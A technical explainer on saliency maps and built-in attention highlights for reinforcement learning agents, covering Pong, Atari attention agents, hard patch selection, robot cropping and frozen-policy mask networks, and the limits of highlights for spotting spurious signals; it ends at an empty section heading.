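# Explaining an Agent by Highlighting the Inputs It Uses: Strengths and Limits

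## What it means to highlight the inputs an agent uses

A highlight is a map that scores each part of an agent's input by its importance to the action the agent chose. An agent here is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action, such as a program that plays a video game or a controller that moves a robot arm. Researchers usually draw the highlight as bright or coloured regions over the image the agent received, and most call it a saliency map. Computer vision researchers first used these maps to explain why a network gave a picture a certain label, and people who study agents adopted them in the mid-2010s. The maps are now used well beyond games. For example, *GRAF-VLA* (2026) describes a method for robots that scores the camera image, the words of the instruction and the readings of the robot's own state. Highlights are useful in practice mainly because they might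 help a person notice that an agent relies on something it should not.

### An agent that learns to play Pong

The Atari game Pong is a convenient example because it has only two paddles and a ball. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up. The agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left one. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent has six actions. It can stay, move up or move down, each with or without the fire button, which starts play after a reset.

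At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward. In the design introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the observation is the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The agent needs several images because a single one shows where the ball is but not where it is going. The reward is the change in the score: +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 at every other step. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, and the reward for a good shot may come many steps later. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the agent by trial and error to increase its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

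The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, here a neural network. The network of Mnih and colleagues outputs one number per action, called an action value or Q-value. Each value estimates the return that follows if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the largest value, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in code, except when it picks at random to explore. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. The network of Mnih and colleagues computes all the action values in one forward pass, while some earlier designs took the action as an input along with the image and so needed a separate pass for each action.

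Other agents have two kinds of output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studies a Pong agent whose network outputs a score for each action, which a final step turns into probabilities, and a value estimate, which is the future reward the network predicts from the current situation. A highlight can show which inputs matter for either output. The two maps often differ, because an input that matters for judging how the game stands may not matter for choosing the next move. The action scores are the relevant output for studying what an agent relies on when it acts.

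### What a highlight shows and what it leaves open

Greydanus and colleagues measure how much the policy changes when they remove information from each location in the frame by blurring it. The more the action scores change when they blur the ball, for example, the higher the ball's score in the highlight. Other methods measure importance differently, but they all try to identify which parts of a given input mattered for a given action.

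A highlight shows which parts of the input mattered, but not why. In frames where the ball was approaching the agent's paddle, Greydanus and colleagues found the highlight almost entirely on that paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that wins the point, exploiting the fully predictable movement of the ball and the opponent. They may well be right, but they inferred this explanation from a map that shows only where the highlight is.

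Inferring what an agent is aiming at is riskier still. In Breakout, another Atari game, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, mirrored the wall so that a gap in it moved to the other side, and the pattern of highlighting did not move with it. A highlight on the gap is therefore weak evidence that the agent is aiming there, and a map for one frame is a poor guide to what the agent would do in another, even a very similar one. Researchers draw such conclusions anyway. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on saliency maps of agents, from 11 papers, and 40 of them went beyond the location of the bright regions to explain what the agent had learned.

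A highlight can also miss a reason. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* that altering a frame cannot reveal that a decision depends on something absent from it, such as an enemy that has not yet appeared.

### Five families of methods

Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input value, so a pixel scores high if a tiny change in it would change the action score. Perturbation methods alter one part of the input at a time, for example by blurring it, and measure how the output changes. Object-based methods first locate whole objects in the image, such as a paddle or the ball, and then do the same to them. Attention methods use attention weights as the highlight. These are non-negative numbers, usually summing to one, that a layer inside the agent uses to combine information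 from different parts of its input. Mask-network methods train an additional network to predict which parts of the input a finished policy needs. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses this approach, reports that agents typically depend on a few small regions, such as the lane markings in a driving task or the players, net and ball in a tennis game.

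Only gradient methods need a backward pass, which computes derivatives by working from the output back to the input. The other four families need only forward computation when they are used, but the amount varies widely. A perturbation method runs the policy again for every part of the input it alters. For the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues, this means about 256 extra forward passes per frame, because each frame is 80 by 80 pixels and the method computes one score for every five pixels in each direction. An object-based method needs one extra pass per object, so only a handful. A mask network is trained separately beforehand and then needs one run. An attention layer needs no extra pass because the agent must compute its attention weights in order to act.

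These boundaries are conventions, and authors draw them differently. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) puts layer-wise relevance propagation in its own category. Like gradient methods, this technique works backward from the output, but it divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer instead of taking derivatives. *GRAF-VLA* weights attention by gradients, so it belongs to both families and loses the advantage of needing only a forward pass.

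### Where highlights stand among explanations of agents

Highlights are one branch of explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make the behaviour of such agents understandable. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort 49 papers into three categories by what each method explains. The first, "feature importance", holds methods that identify what in the current input led to a single action. The second covers how training and the task influenced the agent, for example through particular experiences or rewards, and the third covers summaries of long-term behaviour. Feature importance includes saliency maps, policies in the form of readable decision trees, and explanations in words. They divide saliency maps into gradient, perturbation, object and attention types, and place the mask network under attention.

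Saulières (2026), in a survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and classifies each method by what it explains and how. The methods explain a whole policy (176 works), a sequence of steps (13) or a single action (90). Among the methods for single actions, 54 rely on feature importance, and 32 of these produce saliency maps. The most common source of these maps is attention (15), which also takes the least work to produce, followed by perturbation (10, including object masking) and gradients (7).

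Both surveys treat a highlight as an explanation of one choice at one moment. Milani and colleagues note that feature-importance methods do not convey plans or subtasks. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), which divides the field by feature, state, dataset and model, likewise finds that feature-level methods are often limited to low-level features. Someone looking for a flaw in an agent therefore has to examine one frame after another, because a bad habit is a property of the policy across many situations.

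### Spurious signals

The flaw here is reliance on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the right answer in training but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag in an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears in all the training images of young children, a network that should estimate age from the bones can learn to recognise the tag instead. Its answers will look excellent until it is given a young child's X-ray without the tag. No formula determines which signals are spurious, and Adebayo and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the domain.

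The training data can contain such a signal without the network using it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which arises when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A highlight is interesting because it might reveal the shortcut.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes Pong agents trained against a programmed opponent whose paddle always followed the ball. The height of that paddle therefore revealed the height of the ball, and the results suggested that the agents used it as a second indicator of where the ball was. Such an agent is likely to do badly against a human, whose paddle doesn't always follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that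 received an extra reward for keeping their own paddle level with the ball and mastered the game without relying on the opponent's paddle.

If a highlight for the first kind of agent falls on the opponent's paddle, it might not worry anyone. A good player watches the opponent in order to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it, so the highlight fits both the good reason for using the paddle and the bad one. A highlighted hospital tag is easier to recognize as a problem, because it looks out of place to anyone who thinks about what it is.

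### Faithful and plausible highlights

A highlight is faithful if it marks the inputs that determined the action, and plausible if it marks the inputs a person would expect to matter, whether or not the agent used them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw this distinction for language-processing systems, and it applies unchanged to agents. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning.

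If an agent playing Pong relies on a spurious signal but the highlight falls on the ball, a person inspecting the agent will be wrongly reassured. The most useful warning is a highlight that is faithful but implausible, meaning that it marks a region the agent uses but no sensible player would need. The opponent's paddle is a difficult case because a highlight there can be both faithful and plausible, and still give no warning.

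People cannot judge by eye whether a highlight is faithful. They would already have to know what the model used, and then, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, they would not need the explanation. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compares the parts of a game screen that agents and people find important, using the attention of expert players as a reference. This can expose an agent that overlooks something it needs, but a close match shows only that a highlight is plausible, not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating a heat map as a claim that can be tested, for instance by erasing the marked parts and checking whether the decision changes. They expect no method to pass every such test, so they prefer to ask how faithful a highlight is, for which model and on which inputs. They also do not exempt models with built-in explanations, such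 as attention, from testing.

### Two claims

The claim that highlights take little computation is strongest for agents with an attention layer, where the forward pass that chooses the action also produces the highlights. Highlights may, however, leave a person unaware of a spurious signal. The main evidence for this is an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether an image classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations tested helped people who had not been warned about the signal.

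The two claims come from different sources. That experiment used dog-breed classifiers and produced highlights only with a gradient method. It didn't examine an agent's attention map, so separate evidence is needed to show whether attention maps, the highlights that take the least computation, share the weakness.

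## Highlights from an attention layer built into the agent

The design of an agent's attention layer determines how much a person can infer from its highlights. It is especially important whether information from regions outside the highlight can still affect the agent's action. The Atari agent of Mott and colleagues is the usual point of comparison, and later designs are easiest to understand as changes to it.

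### From the screen to the action

The agent receives a colour image of the screen, 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Its vision network converts the image X(t) at time t into a grid O(t) of 27 by 20 cells, each with 128 numbers that describe the area around it:

O(t), s_vis(t) = vis(X(t), s_vis(t − 1))

The vision network starts with convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the image. It ends with a recurrent layer, which carries a state s_vis from one time step to the next, so a cell can also reflect movement.

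The agent then splits the 128 numbers in each cell. Eight form the cell's key, which helps determine how much attention the cell gets, and the other 120 form its value, the content the cell can pass on. The agent attaches the same 64 fixed numbers, which encode the cell's position on the grid, to both the key and the value, so the complete key has 72 numbers and the complete value has 184.

A separate recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), serves as the agent's memory and chooses its actions. At each step, a small query network produces four queries of 72 numbers each from the LSTM's state at the previous step, without using the current image.

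Each query q produces its own map. The agent compares the query with the key K of every cell by taking their inner product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

score(i, j) = Σ q(l) · K(i, j, l)

Here i and j are the cell's row and column, and the sum runs over the 72 numbers l. A softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one over the grid:

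A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i′, j′))

The agent multiplies each cell's value V by its weight and adds up the results over the whole grid. This gives an answer of 184 numbers, one for each channel c of the values:

a(c) = Σ A(i, j) · V(i, j, c)

The four answers go into the LSTM together with the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The LSTM updates its state s and produces the output o, from which the agent gets its action scores and its value estimate:

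o(t), s(t) = LSTM(a¹, …, a⁴, q¹, …, q⁴, s(t − 1))

The highlight is the grid of weights A, enlarged and laid over the screen image. It is informative because the sum over the grid is a bottleneck that all information must pass through before it can affect the action. The sum reduces 540 cells of 184 numbers each (about 99,000 numbers) to four answers of 184 numbers each (736 numbers). A cell whose weight is near zero in all four maps can add very little to those 736 numbers at that step, unless its value is very large.

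### "What" and "where"

Adding up the cells' content alone would discard their layout, since shuffling the grid would not change the sum. The 64 position numbers are added up along with the content, so the LSTM also receives information about where things are.

They also give every query two parts. One part meets the eight content numbers of the key and the other meets the 64 position numbers, and the score is the sum of the two:

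score(i, j) = what(i, j) + where(i, j)

If the position part of a query is all zeros, the query picks out a certain kind of content, such as an enemy, wherever it is on the screen. The LSTM can then read the enemy's location from the position numbers in the answer. If the content part is all zeros, the query retrieves whatever is at a certain place. A query can also use both parts, for example to find enemies in the top left corner.

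Mott and colleagues coloured their maps to show whether content (red) or position (blue) dominated at each point. In the racing game Enduro, one head (their name for a query and its answer) covered the horizon with a mixed query, then followed the approaching cars with one based on content. Another used mostly position to stay on the stretch of road in front of the player's car, whether or not anything was there.

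A bright region can therefore mark an object or just a place, and an ordinary highlight doesn't show which. This matters to someone looking for a flaw because, if the screen layout changes, an agent that attends to a particular object will probably still find it, while one that attends to a fixed place will take in whatever is there instead.

### Queries that come from memory

Mott and colleagues tested whether taking the queries from memory helps by training two variants of the agent on seven games. One learned a fixed set of queries that did not depend on the LSTM's state. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the length of its key. In both, the vision network alone determined the map. The full agent reached a median of 541% of a human player's score, and each variant reached about 275%.

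The result was less uniform than these medians suggest. Enduro was the median game for both variants, and the full agent also scored 275% there. The full agent was clearly ahead in five of the other games, including Berzerk, where it scored 1,154% against the variants' 285% and 334%. In Seaquest, however, it scored only 28%, against 1,436% for the variant with fixed queries. Mott and colleagues suggest that Seaquest requires little sequential decision-making because its enemies follow such a regular pattern.

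Queries computed from the agent's memory usually help, but they make the highlight harder to interpret. The same frame can produce different highlights depending on what happened before it, so a person who examines a single frame cannot tell what the highlight would have been after a different history.

### A weight is not a contribution

Even in this design, the brightest region may not have contributed most. Consider a grid of four cells, A to D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the cell's weight. Each cell also has a value, which in this example is a single number.

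| Cell | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 9% |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.47 | 68% |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D | −1 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.16 | 23% |

The answer is 0.70. In the highlight, A would be by far the brightest cell and D almost black, yet D contributes more than twice as much as A, and B contributes the most. A cell's contribution is its weight times its value, but the highlight shows only the weight.

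In real networks each value is a list of numbers, and its length as a vector replaces the single number used here. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, a language model. BERT puts very large weights on the markers that separate passages of text, and earlier researchers had wondered what the markers were for. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by these weights were short, so the markers contributed little. This supports the idea that a head with nothing to collect puts its weight on the markers, because its weights have to sum to one.

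The weights in an agent's softmax layer must also sum to one, so a bright region may sometimes be a place where the weight has little effect. This can only be partly true in Mott's agent, because each value includes fixed position numbers. A bright cell therefore always passes on its location, even if its content is close to zero.

It is less clear how often weights are misleading. In BERT, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, much less than in the four-cell example, and for ordinary words there was almost no relation between weight and length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found a stronger effect in GPT-2, another language model, where some inputs with low weights had much longer vectors. It points out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

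Mott and colleagues tested whether an agent needs the dark cells in its attention maps. They set every weight below a tenth of the largest in its map to zero and rescaled the rest. In the four-cell example, this would remove D and lower the answer from 0.70 to 0.56. In four Atari games, the agent still got 88% to 116% of its usual score, with margins of error of 11 to 29 points. The dark cells together apparently contributed little that the agent needed, but the test does not show whether the brighter cells are in the right order.

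A large contribution to the answer may also have little effect on the action, because later layers may not use it. *OGAM* (2026), a method for monitoring robots, therefore uses gradients to weight attention by its influence on the predicted action. It then adds up the weighted attention for each object in the scene, such as the named target or the gripper. This brings the highlight closer to what determined the action, but it requires a backward pass.

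Many researchers still interpret the plain attention weights. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) does so for simulated driving agents. In the model trained with the complete reward, attention to other road users tended to rise with collision risk (mean correlation 0.29 over 31 scenarios). The paper suggests using attention to check that a reward function leads an agent to monitor the right things. This check would work only if the weights reflect how much each input influences the agent's decisions, which a correlation with risk does not establish. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) more cautiously describes its robot policy's attention maps as a qualitative diagnostic rather than a causal attribution.

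### Drawing the weights back onto the image

Mott and colleagues designed a new agent around attention, whereas Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, 2019) wanted to change an existing one as little as possible. They took a standard Atari network, which receives the usual four small grey images, and inserted a small attention module between its convolutional layers and the layers that choose the action. The module computes one number for each cell of the last convolutional layer, and the agent multiplies every value in the cell by that number.

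The module uses the SoftPlus function, ln(1 + eˣ), instead of a softmax. Its outputs are always positive but do not have to sum to one, so one cell can become brighter without another becoming dimmer. When Nikulin and colleagues forced them to sum to one, scores fell in five of six games. The module also leaves out the sum over the grid, so each cell keeps its place and the agent needs no position numbers. A version that added up the cells played worse, probably because the sum discarded information about where things were.

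Without the sum, however, the module has no comparable bottleneck. A cell with a small number is fainter but still present, and the next layer has separate connections to every cell, so it can learn to amplify a faint one. The agent necessarily applied these numbers in choosing its action, but dark cells may still have been important.

The numbers belong to the cells of an inner layer, so showing them on the input requires choosing which pixels to colour. Each cell has a receptive field, the area of the input that can influence it. Nikulin and colleagues colour each cell's whole receptive field in proportion to the cell's number, and add up the colours where fields overlap. For example, if two neighbouring cells have 0.2 and 0.9, their overlap gets 1.1 and is brighter than the rest of either field. Pixels in the middle of the image belong to more receptive fields than pixels at the edge,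 so the map would be brightest in the middle even if every cell had the same number.

In the standard network, each cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field of 36 by 36 pixels, almost a fifth of the image, so the highlights are coarse. Nikulin and colleagues also built a "Dense" version with much smaller receptive fields. Its maps are sharp enough to show single objects, but the agent played worse. Moving the module to an earlier layer, where receptive fields are small, did not help because the maps became less coherent.

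*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) traces a different error to the same cause. Many researchers stretch the grid of weights to the size of the image, which assumes that each cell covers a separate tile. But convolutional layers usually apply their detectors to overlapping windows, and then the stretched map is misaligned with the image. For example, if an image is 84 pixels wide and a layer uses 8-pixel windows starting every 4 pixels, there are 20 windows, and the stretched map gives each one a strip 4.2 pixels wide. The last window covers pixels 76 to 84, but its strip covers only the last 4.2 of them. An object in an overlap also appears in several windows, so it may light up in more than one place.

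Their Interpretable Feature Extractor avoids this by starting with convolutions whose windows do not overlap, so each cell of their output corresponds to exactly one tile of the image. A small network scores each cell from its own content, a softmax turns the scores into a single map of weights, and the agent multiplies each cell by its weight. Overlapping layers come only after this step, and they are included because the agent learns less well without them.

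Pham and Cangelosi compared their maps by eye with those of Mott's agent. In Space Invaders, one of Mott's four maps was displaced to the upper left of the enemies and another to the lower left, while Pham and Cangelosi's map lay on the enemies. They acknowledge that no standard measure of interpretability exists, so the comparison shows that their maps are more plausible. It is also evidence that the maps are placed more accurately, which follows from the design. Later layers can still amplify a faint cell, so processing after the attention layer is no more restricted than in the agent of Nikulin and colleagues.

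The tiles also do not separate moments in time. The main version of the agent receives four consecutive frames at once, and a moving ball leaves a trail of bright spots in the map. A person cannot tell from the trail which of the four positions mattered.

### What a bright cell may contain

A cell can contain information from somewhere else, so even a perfectly placed highlight can mark the wrong source. This is a more serious problem than colours being drawn in the wrong place.

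In Mott's agent, a cell in the recurrent layer can in principle contain information from anywhere on the screen after about 25 steps. The first convolutional layer has windows of 8 by 8 pixels, one every 4 pixels. The next combines 4 by 4 of the resulting cells, so each of its cells depends on a square of 20 by 20 pixels. The recurrent layer then combines each cell with its immediate neighbours, both in the new grid and in the state it kept from the previous step. Information can therefore move one cell further at every step, and the grid is 27 cells high.

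A bright cell over the ball in Pong might then carry information about the opponent's paddle. The agent could learn to put that information there, because training covers sequences of 50 steps and nothing in the reward discourages it, but the attention map can't show whether it does.

The LSTM also keeps information from earlier answers, so the action can depend on something that was bright on the attention map ten steps ago and is dark now. Memory is meant to work this way, but a person looking for a spurious signal has to watch the maps over time, since the signal may have been bright only briefly before the action it influenced.

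These routes weaken conclusions about dark regions more than conclusions about bright ones. When the opponent's paddle is bright, the agent is probably using something from that area, but when it is dark, the agent may still have the information from a neighbouring cell or an earlier frame.

### Selecting a few patches and discarding the rest

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built a stricter bottleneck. Their agent plays a car-racing game and a game based on Doom in which it must dodge fireballs. It shrinks each image to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, one every 4 pixels, which gives 23 rows of 23 patches, or 529 in all. Each patch is 147 numbers, three colour values for each pixel.

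The agent has no separate query from memory. It computes a key and a query of four numbers for every patch and compares all patches with each other:

A = softmax( (X·W_k)(X·W_q)ᵀ / √147 )

X is the table of all patches, W_k and W_q are learned matrices, and the softmax makes each row of A sum to one. Tang and colleagues describe this as a vote in which each patch has one vote to divide among all the patches, including itself. Row i contains the votes that patch i gives, and column j contains the votes that patch j receives. The sum of column j is the importance of patch j. There are 529 patches and therefore 529 votes, so if every patch received the same total, that total would be 1.

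The agent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals and passes only the row and column of each patch's centre, not its content, to the controller, a small LSTM that chooses the action. The controller receives 20 numbers per frame. Sorting and discarding patches have no useful derivatives, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and favours the ones that score well.

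The controller receives nothing from the current frame except the positions of the ten highlighted patches. A soft map cannot guarantee this, because it can let through a little information from the other 519. There is also no recurrent vision network that could have moved information between patches beforehand.

The guarantee can rule out some explanations. In the Doom game, several of the selected patches fell on the panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait in the middle. The controller receives only the portrait's position, not the picture, so it cannot be reading the player's condition from the portrait. Tang and colleagues suspect that it uses the panel as a fixed point for judging how far away the fireballs are.

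### Influence through the selection itself

The guarantee covers what the controller receives, but not why those ten patches were selected. Every patch votes, so a patch that receives few votes can still change which others are selected, and so influence the action without appearing in the highlight.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few input features, and a predictor gives an answer based only on those features. In one test on images of handwritten digits, the selector could pick just one pixel per image, yet the predictor still identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. A single pixel's value does not contain enough information for that. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the location of the pixel it picked.

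Jethani and colleagues also prove that such systems tend to leave out any feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. The selector can use the test result to choose between the two images, and the predictor can infer the result from which image it receives. The explanation then marks the image and omits the blood test, although the test mattered for every patient. *Hide&Seek* (2026) calls such inputs "switch features" and extends the analysis to more general cases.

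Tang's agent has the same basic structure, because the selection and the controller evolve together and the controller receives only the positions of the selected patches. Suppose a small marker in the corner of the screen happened to predict left turns during training. The marker could shift votes towards patches on the left edge of the road. All ten highlighted patches would lie on the road, where a person would expect them, and the marker would not be highlighted. The classifier results show that this can happen when a selector and a predictor learn together, but not how often it happens in agents, which are trained differently.

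Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, describe a harmless case that may work this way. They replaced the square patches with regions of similar colour. Their agent reduces the image to at most eight colours, finds the connected regions, and describes each one with 11 numbers, such as its colour, area and centre. In the racing game, this gives about 13 regions per frame instead of 529 patches. The agent counts votes among the regions much as it did among the patches, but keeps only the winner and passes only its centre to the controller.

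In the racing game, the winner is usually the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie in the direction of the next turn. Red markings appear on the track at corners, and the agent began to separate them from the road during training. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the markings help by voting for the grass next to them. If so, the markings influence the steering even though only the grass is highlighted.

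Their Doom agent reveals a different gap, between what a controller receives and what it uses. Its colour-reduction step removes the fireballs from the image, so the agent cannot respond to them. It follows the rightmost monster and moves steadily from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at its current position. It did about as well as a patch-based agent that Pinto and Tavares trained for comparison, whose highlights did fall on fireballs. They suggest that the patch-based controller may also have relied on rhythmic movement and ignored the fireballs' positions. This is a conjecture, but a hard selection shows only which patches the controller received, not whether it used them. A version that passed on ten regions seemed to respond more to fireballs and scored higher.

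### Counting the open paths

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, aim to make the selection of inputs depend on less of the image. They criticise agents that compute a mask M(s) from the image s and give the policy only the masked image, because the network that computes the mask still receives the whole image. An irrelevant change could therefore alter the mask, and nobody knows how the network will behave in unfamiliar scenes.

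The agent has several attention layers in which cells exchange information. For each pair of cells, it sets the connection between them to open (1) or closed (0). In the first attention layer, this setting depends only on those two cells.

With several layers, a map of one layer's weights is no longer enough. If cell A is open to cell B in one layer and B is open to the output in the next, A can affect the action without any direct connection to the output. Horsch and colleagues therefore count all open paths. If Mˡ is the table of ones and zeros for layer l, they multiply the tables one after another,

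(Mᴸ + I) … (M² + I)(M¹ + I)

where I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the information each cell carries forward by itself. A final table, for the step that combines all the cells into a single output, completes the count. During training, a penalty pushes the number of open paths towards a target, normally 5% of the maximum.

A cell with no open path to the output cannot pass on its content, however large its value is, whereas a cell with a small softmax weight still can. But some of the earlier gaps remain. Convolutional layers produce the cells, so each cell still covers a receptive field that overlaps with others. A cell's content can also help close a connection, which may affect the action. In later layers, the decisions about which connections to open depend on cells that have already combined information from several places.

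In the game Dodgeball, the player must avoid walls, enemies and flying balls. An ordinary attention agent's attention map covered distant enemies and parts of the walls. The sparse agent's map covered mainly the player's surroundings, in both training and new levels. The sparse agent also did better in new levels, which fits the idea that it relied on fewer irrelevant details.

### Cropping the image for a robot

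Researchers have since extended hard selection from games to robots. *Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Seeker, a module that selects which part of a camera image to pass to a robot arm's policy. A pretrained image network divides the image into 14 by 14 patches. Seeker starts with a query based on the task and the robot's own state, such as the position of its gripper. Three times, it uses the query to retrieve information from the patches and updates the query with the result. Seeker's later queries therefore also depend on the current image, whereas Mott's depend only on memory.

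Seeker then ranks the patches by their final attention weights and keeps the fewest whose weights add up to more than 0.8. It crops the image to a box around them. A separate policy, trained on the cropped images, chooses the robot's movements. Seeker learns to find the relevant objects without being given their locations, because finding them helps it predict the movements in human demonstrations.

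The policy receives no pixels from outside the box in that camera's image. It does receive the box's position and size, so the choice of box can carry information, as in Tang's agent. It also receives the robot's state and the full image from a second camera on the robot's wrist. A highlight on the first camera's image covers only one of these sources.

The second camera can also change what the highlight means. When Zhuang and colleagues trained Seeker on both views together, the box in the first view sometimes moved to the next target while the robot was still handling the current one. The wrist camera already showed the current object well. Someone watching only the first view might have concluded that the robot was working on the wrong object. Zhuang and colleagues avoided this by training on the first view alone before adding the second.

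Early in training, Seeker's attention could settle on spurious details of the image, and blending random textures into half of the training images helped to prevent this. A problem remains when the robot's state is enough to predict the next movement, for example because an object is always in the same place. Training then does little to teach Seeker to locate the object. The robot may perform well while its highlight reveals little about what it is doing, and the weakness may appear only when someone moves the object.

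## Highlights for agents that were not built to give them

Most agents have no attention layer designed to provide highlights, and adding one means retraining the agent. To inspect a finished agent, one can train a mask network instead. Large transformers, which now control robots and operate computer screens, already compute many attention weights, but these weights were not designed to serve as highlights.

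### Training a mask for a frozen policy

SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network) is the mask network whose highlights fell on lane markings and tennis players. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2020) start with a trained policy f and freeze it so that its behaviour cannot change. They run it to collect 50,000 images, each paired with the policy's action. SSINet trains only on these pairs, so nobody has to label anything.

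SSINet encodes the image s with the policy's own frozen image-processing layers. A decoder, the only part that learns, then expands the result into a mask g(s) as large as the image. Each mask value lies between 0, which blacks a pixel out, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the image by the mask gives the masked image g(s) ⊙ s, and the policy runs again on that. The decoder learns to minimise

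L = Σ ½ ‖f(g(s) ⊙ s) − a‖² + α ‖g(s)‖₁

Here a is the action the policy chose on the full image, and the sum runs over a batch of images. The first term is half the squared difference between the two actions. The second adds up all the mask values and multiplies the total by a positive number α, so every pixel the mask keeps increases the loss.

Both terms are necessary because the first alone would allow a mask of ones, which preserves the action perfectly but explains nothing, and the second alone would make the mask entirely black. A pixel stays bright only if darkening it would change the action enough to outweigh the reduction in mask size, and α sets the relative weight of the two. When Shi and colleagues raised α for a driving agent, the mask shrank to the inner sides of the lane lines and the stretches nearest the car. They take the pixels that stay bright at the highest values of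 α to be the most important. The size of the bright region therefore depends on α as well as on the policy. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (2019) had already combined a frozen network, a mask network and a penalty on mask size to explain classifiers.

The main test used Duckietown, a driving simulator in which the agent receives a colour image and sets its speed and steering. Training took place on one map. Shi and colleagues then ran the policy on ten maps, with full images and with masked ones, for 15 episodes each. The masked images led to a higher average return on nine of the ten maps.

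Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks highlight the information relevant to the task, which seems right. But the policy drove better with the masks than without them, so the masks did not keep everything that influenced its actions. Unfamiliar backgrounds probably disturbed the policy, and the masks blacked them out. If so, the highlights omitted an influence on the policy that a person looking for a flaw would have wanted to see.

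The highlights did sometimes fall on the background. At a corner surrounded by grass and a lake, the highlight shifted from the white edge line to the grass and water, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the agent, but the decoder had not trained on such scenes either, so it may have caused part of the error in the highlight.

A comparison of three training algorithms is more encouraging. Shi and colleagues marked the lane lines by hand and measured how much of the lines each mask covered and how much background it removed. The masks for policies trained with SAC and TD3 covered nearly all of the lines but also a lot of background. On every map tested, both policies drove worse than one trained with the third algorithm, PPO. The masks came from the training map, so they could have served as a warning before anyone moved the agents to other maps. However, the comparison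 covers only three algorithms, and the policies also differed in other ways.

In *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to sequences. Their loss adds up errors over an episode and counts changes in the value estimate as well as in the action. The method also works for agents with memory. The network masks each of the last four frames separately, so a person can tell a car's present position from its earlier ones. To test the masks, they trained policies on only the highlighted pixels. In Enduro, the average return was 2,903 with their highlights, 1,741 with those from a perturbation method and 819 with those from a gradient method. The highlighted pixels evidently contain enough information to play the game well, but the original agent may not have relied on them.

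### Matching rewards instead of actions

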